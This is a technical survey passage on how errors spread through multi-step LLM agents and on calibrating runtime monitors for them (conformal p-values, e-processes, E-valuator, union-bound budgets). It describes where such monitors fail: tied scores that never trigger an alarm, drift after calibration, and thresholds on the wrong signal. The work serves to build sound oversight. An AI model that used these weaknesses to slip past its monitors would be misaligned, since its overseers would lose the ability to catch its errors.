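Only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the evidence for dependence is weak. Dependence is also unlikely because no question uses the answer to another. In the condition whose interval excludes zero, the model got all four questions right in 42% of chains. Multiplying its actual accuracies gives 37%, and multiplying its stated confidences gives 84%. Overconfidence at each step therefore caused much more of the forecast error than dependence did.

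The second experiment used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent acts, sees the result and acts again, for up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes and Llama-3.1-8B played 416. Both covered the same 134 games several times, so Lin and colleagues could compare repeats of one game and avoid mistaking a hard game for a spreading error. They tried three definitions of a correct step:

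| A step counts as correct if | Coupling, Qwen3.5-9B | Coupling, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| It does not move the agent further from the goal | 0.035 (0.002 to 0.067) | 0.021 (−0.006 to 0.047) |
| The action is admissible | 0.178 (0.123 to 0.236) | 0.267 (0.202 to 0.329) |
| It makes strict progress | 0.395 (0.304 to 0.478) | 0.265 (0.119 to 0.404) |

Coupling was clearly positive in both models under the two stricter definitions. Almost every step satisfied the first definition (96% for Llama), which left little variation to measure. Even so, the independent-steps model fitted Qwen's runs badly under that definition. It predicted that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the predicted figure was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

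These steps are household actions, and the errors include all kinds, not just false alarms. Errors clustered in the same runs, so more runs were error-free than multiplying the per-step success rates would predict. If two confirming stages each had a 5% false alarm rate, a correlation of 0.178 between their false alarms would raise the share of harmless cases that both flag from 0.25% to 1.1%.

The agents' stated confidence gave little warning of errors. At the first wrong step of an episode, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 86% and Llama's was 84%. By Markov's inequality, a rule that halted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 50% would have missed at least two-thirds of these steps. After a first error, only 10% of Qwen's episodes and 8% of Llama's succeeded.

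### Errors planted in teams of agents

In ALFWorld, a single agent reads its own earlier steps. When one agent hands work to another, the receiving agent may also restate an error in a form that is harder to check. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false claims at the first stage of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. Later stages used a wrong figure in a calculation, wrote the result into a narrative, and approved a conclusion that included it. GPT-4o, now an old model, detected 72.0% of the false claims at the first stage and 50.9% at the fourth.

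They estimated the probability that a false claim escapes at each hand-off as 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. If each probability applied to the false claims that had escaped the previous hand-off, 10.6% of the original false claims would get through all three. But they report that 23.7% survived undetected in the final output, so the two results must be based on different counts. Multiplying the three probabilities is therefore not a sound way to forecast how many false claims will reach the end.

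With the same retrieval tools, 16.2% of planted false claims survived when every hand-off was checked, while 58.4% survived a single check at the end, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than with no check. Part of the advantage may come from checking more often. These rates measure how often false claims get past a checker, so they describe how a false alarm would pass between agents once it exists. They don't measure how often agents produce one unprompted, or how many true claims the checks would reject.

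The damage from a planted error also depends on whether one agent or all of them receive it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared six workflows: a sequence, parallel agents that vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a loop with a fixed number of feedback rounds, and a mesh. The agents ran on three Qwen models and answered questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error in the input shared by all agents lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The same kind of error given to a single agent lowered it by only 2 to 4 points.

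How the agents were connected also mattered. With Qwen2.5-14B, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. In the account-blocking agent, a misleading login record that every stage reads is this kind of error.

Yu and colleagues then asked whether measurements on individual agents could predict the reaction of the whole system. Their model, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), starts from pairs of runs on the same question, one with a planted error and one without. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, on four kinds of error. For each agent $v$, the researchers fit two matrices:

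$$\hat{x}_v^{\text{in}} = A_v \hat{f}_v, \qquad \hat{x}_v^{\text{out}} = M_v \hat{x}_v^{\text{in}}.$$

Here $\hat{f}_v$ collects the planted difference and the predicted differences in the messages that reach the agent. The matrix $A_v$ turns them into a difference in the agent's input, and $M_v$ turns that into a difference in its output. Applying the matrices in the order the agents run gives a prediction for the final answer without using the test run's intermediate messages.

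Across the three models, the rank correlation between REPA's predicted reactions and the measured ones averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from the planted error to the final output, which ignores the agents in between. REPA is therefore good at ordering conditions from fragile to robust. Its advantage was much smaller in predicting the size of the reaction, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the regression. The researchers checked how reliably language models score differences between outputs, but the check did not cover the scoring used for these predictions. REPA also predicts only how far a planted error will move an answer, which does not give a failure probability or a false alarm rate.

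In a related experiment that measured false alarms, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent and tried to find it from the differences between runs. When they looked only at each agent's own change, they found the fault 43% of the time, with a false positive rate of 23%. Allowing for changes inherited from earlier agents raised the success rate to 77% and cut the false positive rate to 5%. They tested this on one model with one type of fault, but the reason for the improvement is general. A healthy agent that receives a bad message looks faulty to anyone who examines only its output.

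Evidence from errors that researchers did not plant is harder to interpret. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median first error came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed and corrected an error, so these figures overstate how often agents ignore contrary evidence. They do show that a later stage can pass an error on even when it has the facts needed to catch it.

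### A million steps without an error

By contrast, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a run of more than a million steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves. The run used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model's chance of finishing without a mistake would have been practically zero.

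They gave each move to a fresh agent, sampled several answers, and accepted the first answer to lead every other by $k$ votes. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the lead they used, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution has a 99.9% chance of being correct. At 99% accuracy, that chance would be only 34%, but a lead of four would raise it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method remains practical for very long tasks.

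Several features of the task made this possible. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to plan. Every move had one correct answer, and the program could count votes by exact comparison. Each agent saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so it had no long history of mistakes to imitate. The vote took place before each hand-off, so the next agent started from a correct position.

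The samples also had to make mostly different mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs never erred on the same step, but this is weak evidence that their errors were independent. With an error rate of one in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.1 would produce only about one shared error. In the full run, Meyerson and colleagues found more steps where the first two votes were both wrong than independent errors would produce, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. They reduced shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

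Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, where taking a majority vote at each turn improved Gemma3-12B's results very little. One likely reason is that the model's earlier answers stayed in its context, so all the samples in a vote were generated from the same mistakes.

Repeated sampling removes random errors, but if a wrong answer is the most likely one, more votes make it more likely to win. Suppose an agent repeatedly asks the same model whether to block an account, stopping when one answer leads by three votes. For a harmless login that the model misjudges 5% of the time, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 0.015%. For a login like the payroll clerk's, where true but misleading facts might produce the wrong verdict 60% of the time, it rises to 77%.

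## Turning a checker's scores into valid alarms during a run

A separate checker might help the payroll clerk where more votes can't, if its designer knows how often the checker raises false alarms. A language model's confidence score doesn't give that rate.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-valuator* that stopping low-scoring runs can cause many false alarms even when the score is calibrated. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and would complete 100 of them if every run were allowed to finish. A checker gives 900 of the runs a 5% chance of success and the other 100 a 55% chance. Both figures are exactly right, since 45 of the 900 and 55 of the 100 would succeed. An operator who stops every run that scores below 10% will stop 45 of the 100 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 45%. Calibration ensures that 5% of the runs given a 5% chance would succeed,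 but it doesn't limit the share of successful runs that score that low.

### p-values from a calibration set

Hennhöfer and colleagues compute conformal p-values by ranking each new case among harmless ones (the calibration set), which gives a known false-alarm rate. If there are 19 harmless alerts and two of them score at least as high as the new alert, $p = (2 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 3/20 = 0.15$. If the new alert is also harmless and is exchangeable with the other 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It lands in the top three with probability 3/20, so 15% of harmless alerts get a p-value of 0.15 or less. Ties can only make this share smaller.

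The p-values are valid even if the scoring model is poor, but a poor model will rarely give small p-values for real takeovers. The designer still has to fit the model on separate data, because a detector tends to score its own training cases as unusually normal.

Very small p-values require a large calibration set. To flag a single alert out of 100, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% requires a p-value of 0.0005 or less, so a stage needs at least 1,999 harmless alerts in its calibration set.

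The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives an example with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, where any one set has a 48% chance of producing a true error rate above 10%. The excess is usually small (about 95% of sets of this size give a true rate between roughly 7% and 13%), but it affects every later test that uses the same set.

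### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

A conformal p-value suits a stage that judges each case once. But an investigating agent gathers evidence query by query, and its designer wants to stop it as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If the agent tests at the 5% level after each of 20 queries, and the tests are independent, a harmless case has a 64% chance of triggering at least one alarm. The chance is usually lower when the tests use overlapping evidence, but the designer rarely knows how much lower, or how many queries a case will take.

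An e-process avoids the problem. It is a running e-value that starts at 1. In the simplest version, each step multiplies it by a factor whose expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most 1 if the null is true. Suppose every query looks for a trace that appears in 40% of hijacked accounts and 10% of ordinary ones, whatever the earlier queries found. Finding the trace multiplies the e-process by $0.40/0.10 = 4$, and not finding it multiplies the e-process by $0.60/0.90 \approx 0.67$. For an ordinary account, the expected factor is $0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times 0.67 = 1$.

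Ville's inequality limits how often such a process ever becomes large. Under the null,

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha.$$

At $\alpha = 5\%$ the threshold is 20. Suppose the agent finds a trace on the first, third and fourth queries but not the second. The e-process starts at 1 and moves to 4, 2.7, 10.7 and 42.7, so it passes the threshold after the fourth query and the agent can raise an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5% even if the agent checks the e-process after every query or continues for 100 more.

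The proof takes a few lines. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, show the main step for a process built from bets. Because the size of each bet depends only on the past, the expected next value is at most the current value. It follows that no stopping rule can raise the expected value above the starting 1, just as no rule for leaving a casino makes a fair game profitable. Now stop at the first moment $\tau$ when the process reaches $1/\alpha$, or at the end of the case if it never does. The process is worth at least $1/\alpha$ in every case that crosses and at least zero in the rest, so

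$$1 \ge E[E_\tau] \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,P(\text{the process crosses } 1/\alpha),$$

and multiplying by $\alpha$ gives the result.

The agent may choose each query based on the last answer, but it must set the factors for the next answer before seeing it. The factors must also be right for harmless accounts with the same history. If the clerk's single mailbox rule leaves a trace in each of three logs, the factors after the first should be close to 1. An agent that multiplies by 4 each time counts the same innocent fact three times and reaches 64.

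### E-valuator

Nobody has a table of how often every kind of evidence appears in good and bad agent runs. Sadhuka and colleagues built E-valuator to learn the factors from recorded runs. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct result, so a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded. After each step $t$, a separate model, the verifier, gives the run so far a score $S_t$. If the process knew the true probabilities, it would be

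$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \dots, S_t)},$$

where $p_0$ describes the scores of failing runs and $p_1$ those of successful ones. This ratio is an e-process, and under the alternative its logarithm grows at least as fast, on average, as that of any other. Since it uses the whole sequence of scores, it also allows for the resemblance between one score and the next.

Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a simple classifier for each step, which predicts from the scores so far whether a run will succeed. Bayes' rule converts the prediction into the ratio. If 60% of runs succeed overall and the classifier gives a particular run a 20% chance, that run's odds of failure are 4 to 1, compared with 2 to 3 for an average run. Dividing 4 by 2/3 gives $M_t = 6$.

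A learned ratio is only approximately an e-process, so the threshold $1/\alpha$ no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$. E-valuator replaces it with a threshold computed from a second set of recorded runs, all successful. A monitor raises an alarm during a run exactly when the run's largest $M_t$ exceeds the threshold, so each run's maximum accounts for all the repeated checks, however long the run was.

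The procedure sorts the $n$ maxima and picks a threshold high enough to allow for an unlucky sample. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, for example, the threshold from 200 successful runs is the fifth-highest maximum. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, the false alarm rate on future runs is at most $\alpha$. Otherwise the rate could be as high as 100%, so the overall false alarm probability is at most $\alpha + \delta$, or 10% here.

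The minimum number of runs follows from the same reasoning. Consider the true cutoff that only a share $\alpha$ of successful runs exceed. All $n$ maxima fall below it with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$, and then even the highest one is too low a threshold. Keeping that probability at or below $\delta$ requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

When $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, setting a finite threshold requires at least 59 successful runs. With fewer, the procedure sets an infinite threshold and never raises an alarm. Sadhuka and colleagues allocate nine-tenths of the total error to $\alpha$ and one-tenth to $\delta$. With that split, an overall limit of 5% requires 116 successful runs. These counts exclude the runs used to train the classifiers.

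They tested E-valuator on six sets of questions, three in mathematics and three in general or medical knowledge. The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step (all now old). E-valuator's average false alarm rate stayed below the target on every dataset and at every target they tried. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the results at a 40% target were:

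| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Learned ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a threshold from run maxima | 12% | 36% |

A 40% false alarm rate would be far too high for an agent that locks accounts, but it may suit one that uses alarms only to abandon hopeless attempts. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, stopping early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens (the units of text a model generates). The other methods needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

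### When a simple threshold is enough

The last row of the table suggests that a threshold on the raw score misses most failures. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found otherwise. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed value. In one version, they choose the highest value that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{safe calibration runs flagged} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

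With 99 safe calibration runs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the monitor may flag at most four of those runs. This keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over calibration sets. A stricter version, which E-valuator uses, keeps the rate within the limit for all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration sets.

They compared both with E-valuator on MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, and on two collections of harmful conversations. The stricter simple threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator. The simple thresholds raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. That average covers only the failures each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches some difficult cases late will look slower.

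An "anytime" variant of E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%, the levels an operator is most likely to choose. The version that sets its threshold from run maxima stayed within its limit. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen similar violations with Ville's threshold and attributed them to errors in the learned ratio. An operator who has labelled runs should therefore use them to set the threshold, even when theory already provides one.

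The two studies used different verifiers, which may explain why their findings on simple thresholds differ. For two of Sadhuka and colleagues' three agents, the verifier wrote its probability as text, and models tend to give only a few round numbers when asked for a probability this way. When many runs tie at the same score, a threshold has to include or exclude them all. Such ties would be consistent with the 12% false alarm rate in the table, far below the 40% allowed.

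A valid threshold can't make up for an uninformative score. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced Mistral's verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, the share of wrong solutions caught at a limit of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

### Monitors that never raise an alarm

Ties can also prevent a monitor from raising any alarms. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from an agent's steps so far whether the run was about to fail. They set its threshold from the highest score in each successful run, with a false alarm budget of 10%. On four agent benchmarks covering web browsing, customer service and command-line work, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failing runs on average.

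For comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained 48 monitors with a limited number of internal states, each with one risk score. At the same 10% budget, 25 of them raised no alerts on any test run. Huang and colleagues explain why using a related set of monitors for WebArena, the web-browsing benchmark. The budget allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to exceed the threshold, but between 15 and 62 of them, depending on the monitor, reached the highest-risk state at some point. The threshold therefore had to be above the highest possible score, so no run could exceed it.

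These monitors had a false alarm rate of zero, so they satisfied the guarantee. The same can happen with a language model that grades each case as low, medium or high risk. If 12% of harmless cases receive a "high" at some point, no threshold on that grade can keep false alarms within a 10% limit and still raise an alarm. A finer score solves the problem. The neural network gave almost every successful run a different maximum score, so its threshold could fall between those scores.

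Even the neural network slightly exceeded its budget on $\tau^2$-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, with average false alarm rates between 10.8% and 13.1% for the six time horizons it predicted. All six used the same 718 successful runs for calibration and another 718 for testing. With sets of that size, the difference between calibration and test rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so one unlucky split could explain all six results.

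An alarm also has to come early enough for someone to act, because one that comes after the agent has locked the account can only help to undo the damage. A simple anomaly detector in the same comparison caught every failing run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run remained when it raised the alarm.

### When conditions change after calibration

All these thresholds assume that future harmless runs resemble the calibration runs. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested what happens when they stop doing so. They monitored simulated robots while dimming the lights, recolouring objects, moving the camera or wearing down the gripper, without telling the monitor. Their alarm threshold $\tau$ adjusts itself after each successful run:

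$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\,(\text{alarm} - \alpha),$$

where "alarm" is 1 if the monitor raised one and 0 otherwise. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a quiet success lowers it by 0.005. The two balance when one success in ten triggers an alarm. After $N$ successes, the average false alarm rate so far is within $21/N$ of the target, however the conditions have changed.

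The false alarm rate was between 8% and 9% across whole test suites, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed together. The guarantee allows this because it limits only the average over a long period, so the rate can be much higher for a short time. The threshold is also updated using only successful runs, which were rare when both changed. In one suite, 77% of runs failed, leaving only about 14 successes in a block of 60. Using failures as well would not have helped. In the suite where this was tested, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures instead of 94%.

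The method also requires the outcome of each run. Jadhav and colleagues note that stopping a run hides its outcome. If an alarm blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have been harmless, so the operator has to let some flagged cases continue or have a person investigate them.

In a pipeline, changing one stage alters the next stage's inputs, even if the outside world stays the same. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves blocking 5% of the harmless cases that the detect stage passes to it. The team then improves the detector so that it drops the less suspicious half of its false flags. If the remaining half contains all the harmless cases the verifier gets wrong, the verifier's false alarm rate doubles to 10% with no change to the verifier. The number of wrong blocks stays the same here, but any procedure that relies on the 5% figure now uses an outdated rate. A new detector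 that flags different accounts could also increase the number of wrong blocks.

Such shifts can be large. Among the household-robot guardrails, Llama Guard's false alarm rate was about seven times as high on the robot's plans as on the instructions.

Jadhav and colleagues observed something similar in recordings of real robot arms, where the monitor reads the internal activity of the model that controls the arm. Each switch to a new task also meant a new version of that model. They measured how often the monitor scored a failing run higher than a successful one, where guessing would give 50%. The average over four robot models fell from 62% before the switch to 54% after it. For one of the four, the figure was 58% both before and after, so the switch can't explain all of the monitor's weakness.

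Changing the threshold can't correct a poor ranking, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Refitting the monitor's last layer after each run raised the figure to 66%, although these recordings had too few calibration runs to measure false alarms. A new detector in the account-blocking agent therefore requires new calibration cases at every later stage, and possibly a new scoring model.

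### A valid alarm about the wrong thing

Lee and colleagues use no calibration data. They use an e-process to decide when a reasoning model can stop thinking and give its answer. At regular intervals, their method asks the model for its current answer and measures how long that answer has stayed the same. The null hypothesis is that this stability signal does not tend to rise above its recent average. When the e-process reaches $1/\alpha$, the model stops thinking and gives its current answer.

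With half the usual number of tokens, the method, which can also give up on a hopeless problem, answered 57% of questions correctly on average, compared with 44% for the best rule that used calibration data. But Lee and colleagues state that their guarantee applies to the signal, not to whether the answer is correct. Ville's inequality limits how often a signal without an upward trend will trigger a stop, but a model can still settle firmly on a wrong answer.

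At $\alpha = 10\%$, the rule stopped 36% of the runs that would have reached the right answer if left alone, while their answer was still wrong. This share ranged from 19% to 61% across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. At $\alpha = 1\%$, it was still 19% on average.

The null hypothesis about the signal was also usually false, because answers tend to become more stable as a model reasons, whether they are right or wrong. Lee and colleagues give a second bound that allows for this trend by multiplying $\alpha$ by a constant estimated from the data. Their estimates of the constant range from 158 to 1,118, so even at $\alpha = 1\%$ the bound is above 1 for all 12 combinations and therefore uninformative.

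The payroll clerk was locked out for the same reason, because a tiny p-value for an unusual login doesn't establish who controls the account. E-valuator is less prone to this mistake because its calibration runs are labeled by whether the final result was correct. To get the same protection for account blocks, a team needs cases in which someone has established who controlled the account.

### Thresholds for growing data and changing models

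As such labels accumulate, a team will want to recompute its threshold, which is another way of looking at the data repeatedly. A guarantee like E-valuator's holds with high probability for a calibration set of one fixed size. Hultberg and colleagues prove that if the team recomputes the threshold each time the set grows, corrections designed for a fixed size will let the true error rate exceed its limit again and again.

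Their remedy is a wider safety margin. The team chooses a threshold whose false alarm rate on the calibration cases is at most $\alpha - \gamma_n$, where the margin $\gamma_n$ shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(\ln \ln n)/n}$. With high probability, the true rate then stays below $\alpha$ at every size of the calibration set. They also prove that no faster-shrinking margin would work. For a 10% limit with 90% confidence, their formula produces no usable threshold until the team has 53 cases. With 500 cases, the threshold may flag up to 5.4% of them, compared with 6.4% if the guarantee only has to hold at one fixed size. With 5,000 cases, the figures are 8.4% and 9.0%, so requiring the guarantee to hold at every size reduces the allowed share only slightly once the set is large.

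However, the cases must be independent draws from the same distribution as future ones. The method can allow for a shift if the team knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become, but a team that has just replaced its detector is unlikely to know that.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) allows the model to change while it is in use. Its example is a hospital that runs its own medical question-answering model, updates it every week, and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check. The limit applies only to released answers, so it resembles the share of flags that are false more than the false positive rate.

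One method keeps 15 candidate thresholds for the model's confidence, each with its own e-process testing the null hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe. When an answer's confidence clears a threshold, that threshold's e-process rises if the answer passes the check and falls if it fails. The method certifies a threshold once its e-process is large enough, and uses the most permissive threshold certified so far. Until it has certified one, it releases no answers.

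This caution can make certification slow. With a 5% limit on failures and a 5% chance of a wrong certificate, a threshold needs an e-value of about 490, because the 15 candidates share the permitted error. Under Khosravi and Huo's formula for the size of each bet, reaching that value takes more than 2,200 answers, even if all of them pass. The method also uses checks on answers it has not released. If those checks are available before release, the hospital could withhold every answer that fails, so the method is most useful when verdicts arrive late.

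With high probability, the failure rate among released answers never exceeds the limit by more than a margin that shrinks as releases accumulate, plus an allowance for drift. The guarantee assumes that each update uses only past rounds, that less confident answers fail at least as often as more confident ones, and that the model doesn't drift too far between restarts of the e-processes. In 640 simulated streams and five trials with models that learned during use, the method was the only one of ten that met its risk guarantee and kept releasing answers in every setting. It counts only answers that fail the automatic check as failures, so it doesn't count harmful answers that pass.

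## Dividing a fixed error budget among stages in advance

A calibrated threshold limits the errors of one monitor. When a pipeline has several monitors, the simplest way to limit their combined errors is to fix a total in advance and give each stage a share.

### The union bound

Let $E_k$ be the event that stage $k$ errs on a given case, and let $\alpha_k$ be the limit on its probability. The chance that at least one of $K$ stages errs is at most the sum of the limits:

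$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_K) \le \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K.$$

The chance that at least one stage errs is at most the sum of the stages' error rates. This is the union bound, and it holds however the stages' errors depend on one another. The sum counts a case once for every stage that errs on it, so it may overestimate the overall error rate but cannot underestimate it. Giving every stage an equal share of the error budget is called the Bonferroni correction.

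The account-blocking agent might have five detectors, which watch logins, mailbox rules, downloads, password resets and payments, and any of them can trigger a block. If each detector has a false-alarm limit of 1%, at most 5% of harmless accounts raise a false alarm. With every detector at its limit, the figure is 4.9% if they err independently and 1% if they always err on the same accounts. A designer who knew that the errors were independent could raise each limit only to 1.02% while keeping the total within 5%, whereas one who knew that they always coincided could raise each limit to 5%.

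A smaller share of the error budget means a stricter threshold, so the agent misses more takeovers. For example, suppose each detector's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for harmless accounts and 3 for the takeovers it is meant to catch. Suppose also that each takeover shows up at only one detector.

| Limit for the login detector | Limit for each of the other four | Total | Caught, if all five kinds are equally common | Caught, if 60% show up at login |
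|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 25% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 75% | 75% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 5% | 71% | 79% |

Dividing the budget equally to keep the total false alarm rate at 5% lowers detection by about 16 percentage points. Unequal shares recover some of that loss if the designer knows where takeovers tend to appear, but increase it if the designer guesses wrong. The split is best when moving a little of the budget from one detector to another would catch no extra takeovers. The designer has to choose the split before seeing the cases it will apply to.

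Splitting the budget is a mistake if all five stages must confirm a block. The agent then blocks a harmless account only when every stage errs, which can't happen more often than the rarest of the five errors. Each stage could test at 5%, and the agent would still block at most 5% of harmless accounts. If detections are independent, the agent blocks 63% of takeovers when each stage tests at 5%, but only 24% when each tests at 1%.

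### How much of the bound goes unused

Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, measured how far the actual error rate fell below the total budget in a two-stage agent that classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack variant. Each stage returns the set of labels it can't rule out, and it errs if the true label is missing. With a limit of 5% per stage, or 10% in total, at least one stage erred in 7.3% of cases on average across six open models and two datasets. One of the 12 combinations of model and dataset averaged 10.6%. A rate above 10% is possible because the guarantee is an average over calibration sets.

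The stages' errors had a correlation near zero on one dataset and about 0.58 on the other, or 0.30 overall. If both stages err 5% of the time, a correlation of 0.30 lowers the chance of any error from 9.75% to 8.3%, so part of the slack must come from stages that erred less often than their limits allowed. On the dataset with correlated errors, giving the second stage to a different model left the correlation at 0.51. The advice in *Agentic Security* to vary the model would not have helped here, since some cases were simply hard for every model. (Li had fine-tuned all six on the same data, which may have made them more alike.)

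To turn the slack into a tighter guarantee, a team needs labelled cases that show every stage's errors. With audits of 397 or 109 cases, depending on the dataset, the limit that Li could certify averaged 12.4%, which is worse than the 10% the union bound gives without an audit. Audits of 3,500 and 1,376 cases lowered the average to 8.6%, but the limit was below 10% for only seven of the 12 combinations. However, such an audit certifies the particular pipeline in use, which a guarantee averaged over calibration sets does not.

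In longer pipelines, a team that knows how often pairs of stages err together can subtract some of the overlaps. If the team links the stages in a chain or tree, each stage after the first adds at most the errors it does not share with the earlier stage it is linked to. For example, if five stages have 1% limits and each neighbouring pair errs together on 0.3% of cases, the total error rate is at most $5\% - 4 \times 0.3\% = 3.8\%$. If all ten pairs overlap by 0.3%, subtracting every overlap would give 2%, but that is a lower bound on the error rate, not an upper one, because it subtracts a case too many times when three or more stages err on it.

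Li also tested different ways of splitting the budget. With a 5% total, an equal split produced errors in 3.3% of cases, compared with 3.9% and 4.1% for splits that gave one stage 70% of the budget. With a 10% total, the equal split tied with the one that favoured the first stage. All these splits have the same guarantee, so a team can choose among them based on performance.

### One threshold for the whole pipeline

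A team that can run every stage on the same calibration cases does not have to divide the budget at all. Kotte (2026), in *PASC*, takes the largest of the stages' scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ on each case and calibrates a single threshold $q$ for it. All the scores are at most $q$ exactly when the largest one is, so

$$P\left(\max_k s_k \le q\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

covers every stage at once. E-valuator does the same for the steps of a run when it sets its threshold from run maxima. If no scores are tied, the probability is also at most $1 - \alpha + 1/(n+1)$ with $n$ calibration cases, so almost none of the budget goes to waste. For a pipeline in which every stage must confirm, the smallest score can play the same part, because all the scores exceed $q$ exactly when the smallest does.

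Kotte tried this on a pipeline that finds names in news text, links them to a knowledge base and assigns each a type. With a 10% budget, all three stages stayed within the threshold in 96.4% of cases. Splitting the budget equally gave 93.4%, and calibrating each stage at 10% with no correction gave 86.5%.

This experiment can't show which method is tighter, because its calibration and test cases were probably not exchangeable. With a 20% budget, the method covered only 76.6% of cases, short of the 80% target. An unequal split of a 10% budget covered 83.4%, although the union bound guarantees at least 90% on average when cases are exchangeable. Many scores also seem to have been tied. With 1,000 calibration cases and no ties, a 10% budget should have given coverage between 90% and 90.1%, but the method covered 96.4% with both a 5% and a 10% budget.

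Li recommends this approach whenever a team can recalibrate the whole pipeline, and separate shares when the stages come from different vendors or record only pass or fail. Neither approach protects against a change in the data. When Li calibrated a first stage on one dataset and ran it on the other, that stage missed the true label in every case across all 12 tests, even where the model's top choice was still right 78% of the time.

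### When the second threshold depends on the first

Two general methods set thresholds for losses that are more gradual than right or wrong. Conformal risk control handles any loss between 0 and 1 that falls as a setting $\lambda$ rises, such as the share of relevant documents a search leaves out as it retrieves more. It picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which the losses on $n$ calibration cases satisfy

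$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) \le (n+1)\alpha - 1.$$

With 199 cases and a 5% limit, the losses may total at most 9. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 5%. The simple threshold that Schirmer and colleagues tested is the special case in which a false alarm has a loss of 1 and any other outcome has a loss of 0.

Learn-then-test chooses a setting by testing, for each candidate, the null hypothesis that its risk exceeds the limit. If a threshold flags 3 of 200 harmless cases and the limit is 5%, the p-value is about 0.9%, which is the chance of three or fewer flags if the true rate were 5%. The team tests all the candidates while holding the familywise error rate to $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every setting that passes is within the limit, so the team may pick the cheapest of them. Splitting $\delta = 10\%$ equally among ten candidates gives each a test level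 of 1%, so this threshold passes, but it would have failed with four flags.

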